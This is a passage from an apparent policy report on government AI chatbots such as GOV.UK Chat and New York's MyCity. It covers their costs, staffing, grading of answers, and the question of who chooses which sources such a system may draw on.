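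In October 2026, New York City proposed a rule that would require businesses to disclose when customer service is automated, let customers speak to a person, and avoid repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect information, according to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. Letting customers speak to a person is the most demanding requirement for a service that abstains, because every abstention could become a call that someone has to answer. The Government Digital Service hopes eventually to pass users to departmental support within the same chat.

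### What it costs

Published figures seldom isolate the cost of making answers truthful:

| Documented spending | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About £6.2 million in 2025/26 | The GOV.UK app and a related programme, with no separate figure for the chatbot |
| Nearly $600,000 | The foundations of New York's chatbot |
| Over $100 million by October 2025 | All of MyCity, including a childcare portal |
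| About EUR 5,800 | Fees for 551 evaluations in Iceland |

The British figure comes from a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2026). The Markup could not establish what New York's chatbot cost to maintain, so the true total may be well above $600,000. The $100 million includes spending on the rest of MyCity, so setting it against the chatbot's errors would overstate what the chatbot cost.

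The staffing also differed. Civil servants from several professions built GOV.UK Chat within the Government Digital Service, while Anthropic supplied the model, advice and some engineering support, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). New York's technology office had planned to build MyCity itself but lacked the staff, so it hired about 50 outside vendors. The New York City Comptroller found that the office could not produce evidence of the project plans and cost estimates it had paid one vendor for. By 2026 the office planned to hire 24 employees to replace 16 consultants. These failings concern MyCity as a whole, and it's an inference that they contributed to the chatbot's errors. Still, an office that relies on contractors for testing may have no one who can judge an answer after the contract ends.

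Grading is probably not the largest expense. At the fee paid to the Icelandic students, grading the 1,338 answers reviewed in GOV.UK Chat's second pilot would have cost about EUR 14,000. Tax and benefits specialists would charge several times that, but the total would still be small beside the £6.2 million. Specialists' time may be harder to find than the money, because the people who can spot a wrong answer about capital gains tax also write the guidance and handle the difficult calls.

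No published figures cover the calls that GOV.UK Chat saves, the calls that its abstentions cause, or the time and money that people lose by following wrong answers. A full comparison of costs and benefits would include all three. The government's helplines receive more than 100,000 calls a day, according to LITRG, so even a small reduction could pay for a lot of grading. It is not yet known whether the chatbot has reduced calls.

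### Who decides which sources to trust

An approved list of sources works best where one body has the authority to settle the question. The student-finance office sets its own application deadline, so its page is the right source and a blog that disagrees is wrong. A list also makes responsibility clear, because each approved page has an owner who can correct a wrong deadline.

But whoever keeps the list of sources decides what users can find out from the system. GOV.UK Chat can't draw on LITRG's guides, even where they explain a tax rule better than the official page. If a court rejects the tax office's reading of a rule, the chatbot will keep giving that reading until someone changes the page. The Government Digital Service also influences what users find, less visibly, by giving some types of document more weight in its search. This is sensible for finding current guidance, but it is also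 an editorial decision.

The power to choose sources is greatest when the people who hold it have an interest in the answer. If the Home Office chooses which country reports its policy tool can search, it influences the evidence in claims that it also decides. Evans and colleagues fear that a political interest might capture the evaluators of AI systems, and this fear applies equally to the people who approve sources.

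Operators could instead let the system use a wider range of sources and disclose where each claim comes from. Readers could then see who published a page, when, and whether it is reporting or opinion, and they wouldn't have to accept the operator's judgement of it. Disclosure would help most in the asylum cases, where applicants and their lawyers could challenge a report if they knew that a caseworker had relied on it. But it only helps if people look at the sources, and they still couldn't see what the search left out unless the operator published the list of excluded sources with the reasons.

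Independent labelling gives the judgement of sources to someone other than the operator. A rating organisation can publish its criteria, hear complaints from publishers and serve many chatbots, which a small public body could never afford to do alone. The operator would also find it harder to drop a source merely because it is critical. However, editorial power then passes to the rater, and an error by a widely used rater would affect every service that relies on its labels. Ratings of whole sites are also too coarse, as the opinion pieces on the Icelandic news site Vísir showed. Rating individual pages would be fairer but far more expensive.

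Users could instead choose the domains themselves. This suits people who know the field. A caseworker might restrict a search to statutes and rulings, and a voter who distrusts the government could exclude its websites. But the student doesn't know whether the rule she needs is in the tax code or on her university's website. If she picks the wrong one, she may get an abstention or an incomplete answer that looks complete. On political questions, people may also pick sources that confirm what they already think.

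Letting users choose sources also makes testing harder. With only ten optional domains, users could create 1,024 combinations, and no operator could grade a useful sample of answers for each. A service could offer a few tested settings, such as "official sources only" and "official sources and news", but the operator would again decide which sources each one includes.

For a subject as disputed as EU membership, a board with members from both sides could approve the list of sources, publish its reasons for every exclusion and hear appeals. It would need a budget and a way to settle disagreements. If either side could veto a source, the board might exclude the outlets where the debate takes place, and the chatbot would have to abstain on the questions voters most want answered.
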